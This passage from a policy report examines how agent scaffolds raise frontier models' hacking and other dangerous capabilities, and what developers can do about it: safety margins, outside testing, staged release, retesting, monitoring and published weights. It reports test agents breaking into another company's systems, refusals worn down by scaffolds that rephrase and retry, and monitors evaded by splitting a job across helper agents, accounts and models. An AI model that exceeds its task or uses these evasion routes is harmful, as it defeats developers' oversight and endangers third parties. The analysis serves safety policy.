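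The right width for the margin depends on the cost of acting. Suppose the safeguards cost a twentieth as much as the harm expected from releasing a model over the threshold without them. They are then worth adding whenever the chance that the model is over the threshold exceeds 5%, which in the example means any measured score above about 36%. If they cost half as much as the harm, the chance has to exceed 50%, and the cut-off rises to 42.5%. A wide margin is therefore much easier to justify for monitoring and filters than for stopping development.

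Astra is a recent case in which caution proved right. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI tightened its security controls before settling the question, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level. The downsides of this caution are hard to isolate because OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks that summer, after agents in one of its hacking tests had broken into another company's systems. A single correct warning also can't show how often such warnings would be false.

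### Testing in outside scaffolds

A developer can reduce the margin it needs by testing the new model in the best scaffolds from outside the company. If the 45% model reaches 63% in one of three public scaffolds, the developer knows it is over the threshold. If its best score is 54%, the margin only has to cover private scaffolds and later gains.

The computation is affordable. Based on AISI's costs, testing three scaffolds in the hacking example would take roughly $32,000. Staff time is scarcer, and someone has to connect each scaffold and read the failed runs. Testing dangerous abilities in a rich scaffold can also be dangerous. The agents that broke into another company's systems were running a hacking benchmark. OpenAI has since required stronger isolation for work that runs untrusted code and has cut off more of its riskier work from the internet. An outside scaffold may need web access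 to work properly, so an isolated test may underestimate what the model could do in it.

A more basic objection is that these tests leave out private scaffolds, such as XBOW's or a criminal group's.

### Early access for scaffold builders

Companies with private scaffolds can help if they get the model early, as XBOW did with three models in the spring of 2026. A developer could invite one strong scaffold builder for each kind of danger and ask for results before deciding on safeguards. The results would be useful only if the two sides agreed beforehand on the tasks, the budget and the number of attempts. The builder should also run an older model in the same scaffold, to show whether the scaffold helps one model more than the other.

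Each invitation increases the risk that details of the model leak or that someone misuses it. It also gives the invited company a commercial advantage. The arrangement can even increase what users can do on release day, because the builder has time to adapt its scaffold to the new model and some of the gain that would have come later arrives with the release.

The main objection is that the builder has an interest in the result. A company that sells a scaffold benefits from announcing that it brings out hidden abilities, and the company also wants to be invited back. Anthropic says that outside reviewers of its Risk Reports should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success. Some scaffold builders would not meet that standard, but they can still provide measurements if someone independent interprets them.

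### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, the developer first gives a small group access to a model, or to its most dangerous abilities, and widens access later. The first users bring their own scaffolds, so the developer learns what the model can do with them while the release plans are still easy to change.

Most of the recent examples involve hacking ability. According to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, every member company has published a policy that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but setting and testing thresholds for them can be difficult. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. The table of thresholds in its July 2026 policy has no separate entry for cyber attacks, so a company can restrict a model because of its hacking ability without a formal threshold.

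OpenAI has built a more permanent system of tiers, called Daybreak. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported in August 2026 that Daybreak had two levels, Blue and Red, and that only approved users could get GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for security research. The next month, OpenAI announced that Daybreak Blue users would get Astra's advanced hacking abilities after the first group of testers. In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced another specialised model and invited defenders to apply through Daybreak.

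The version of Astra available to ordinary users also refuses many requests. In OpenAI's test of attempts to get prohibited hacking help, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A scaffold can weaken this safeguard by rephrasing refused requests and trying again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses separate filters and monitors high-risk accounts. Even so, developers should test their safeguards, as well as their models, against scaffolds that keep retrying.

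Staged release mainly burdens legitimate users, including defenders who need the model to find flaws before attackers do. The first group's use of the model may also be a poor predictor of later use, because trusted testers have little reason to try what a criminal would, and a few dozen teams will use fewer scaffolds than the public.

Staging also gives defenders only limited time. In its plan for cybersecurity, OpenAI argues that advanced hacking ability is unlikely to stay within a few leading American companies for long, because techniques spread and competitors catch up. But even a few months can be valuable if defenders use them to fix the flaws the model finds. Staging is less useful for dangers that defenders can't reduce in that time.

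### Retesting when scaffolds improve

The tests above provide little information about scaffolds that people build later. A developer can repeat its tests on a fixed schedule, as Anthropic's 2025 policy required, or whenever it learns of a better scaffold. Outsiders can easily check whether a developer follows a schedule, but scheduled tests can detect a sudden jump in capability months late. Retesting when a better scaffold appears can be faster, but someone has to notice the improvement and decide that it matters. Popular scaffolds change so often that a full retest after every update would be impractical.

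A small, regular check could show when a full retest is necessary. Suppose the model scored 54% with the best outside scaffold before release, six points below the threshold. With 100 tasks, the standard error of a score is about 5 points, so a monthly check would often miss a six-point rise. About 620 tasks would reduce the error to 2 points. Each check would then cost about $6,200, at the $10 per attempt that AISI paid for its longest hacking runs. A leading developer could easily afford that, but few sets of dangerous tasks are that large, and repeating a small set would not fully make up for the missing variety.

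The main objection is that testing old models may not be worth the effort. Anyone looking for the most dangerous combination would usually put the new scaffold around the newest model, which the developer is testing anyway. This is a reasonable argument for concentrating on new models, as Anthropic's current policy does. It is weaker if the old model has fewer safeguards, because a scaffold that takes that model over a threshold could be more dangerous than the same scaffold around a new model with strict filters.

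A retest also has to lead to action. Customers will have built products on the model by then, so the developer may be reluctant to restrict it. The developer can make it easier to act by announcing in advance which safeguard will follow each result.

### Monitoring after release

A developer that monitors directly for dangerous use doesn't have to predict which scaffold will cause it. When the developer serves a model from its own computers, every step of an agent's loop passes through those computers. The developer can see the instructions, the tool calls and the results that the scaffold sends back, even if it has never seen the scaffold's code.

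OpenAI says it monitors its own research with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which look at the whole sequence of actions. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of identifying a concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. These steps can take an hour in total, which is short compared with the 12 hours Astra took to build an attack on an operating-system kernel, but long enough for a model to steal a password or delete files.

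OpenAI uses similar monitoring for Astra's customers, and its false alarms will affect some scaffolds more than others. If the monitor stops a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API ends there. A long job could therefore fail in an independent company's scaffold but recover in Codex, and the monitoring would create a gap between the two scaffolds.

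The main weakness of monitoring is that a scaffold can spread a harmful job over many harmless-looking requests. A main agent can give each helper one small piece, and the helpers can run in separate conversations, through different accounts, or on models from several companies. OpenAI has made its safeguards better at connecting conversations and examines more context for high-risk users, but it can't see requests sent to another company's model. Monitoring also requires someone to keep and inspect customers' work, which some users will not accept.

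### When a developer publishes the weights

Several of these remedies depend on the developer keeping control of the model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add filters, close accounts, withdraw a feature or take the model offline. If it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own computers. The developer can't recall those copies when a better scaffold appears.

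| Remedy | Model served by its developer | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Safety margin | Has to last until the next test | Has to last as long as people use the model |
| Outside scaffolds and early access | Can find a problem before or after release | Can prevent harm only before publication |
| Staged release | The developer can widen or narrow access | Possible only until publication |
| Retesting | Can lead to new safeguards | Can warn people, but can't change existing copies |
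| Monitoring | The developer can see requests and stop them | The developer sees nothing on other people's computers |

A model with published weights can need a much larger margin than one its developer serves. Suppose again that the threshold is 60%, that ready-made scaffolds add up to 25 points on release day, and that new scaffolds add another five points every six months. A developer that serves the model and retests it after six months needs a margin of 30 points, so the model counts as below the threshold if it measures under 30%. If people will use the published weights for two years, the margin has to be 45 points, and the cut-off falls to 15%. Later gains may be smaller than this example assumes, but the margin for published weights still has to cover a longer period.

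People who have the weights can also train the model further, to remove its tendency to refuse or to make it work better in a particular scaffold. OpenAI therefore says that tests should include fine-tuning if it plans to publish the weights, and it treats publication as a change that can require a new assessment. Anthropic noted in 2025 that passing its tests of safeguards against misuse might be difficult or impossible for a model with published weights, because fine-tuning would probably remove the safeguards easily.

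Publishing a model's weights does make scaffold effects easier to measure, because outside researchers can run the model in any scaffold, without a company's filters or time limits, and can return to the same version years later. Their results could help other developers set better margins. A developer can get part of this benefit at lower risk by serving the model first, studying how it performs in outside scaffolds for some months, and publishing the weights only if the results are reassuring.

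One company's decision to publish a model can also affect the safeguards on other companies' models. If another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI allows itself to lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm the facts, conclude that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's. A company that tested its model only in a plain scaffold before publishing the weights could therefore trigger this change without knowing that its model had reached the threshold.
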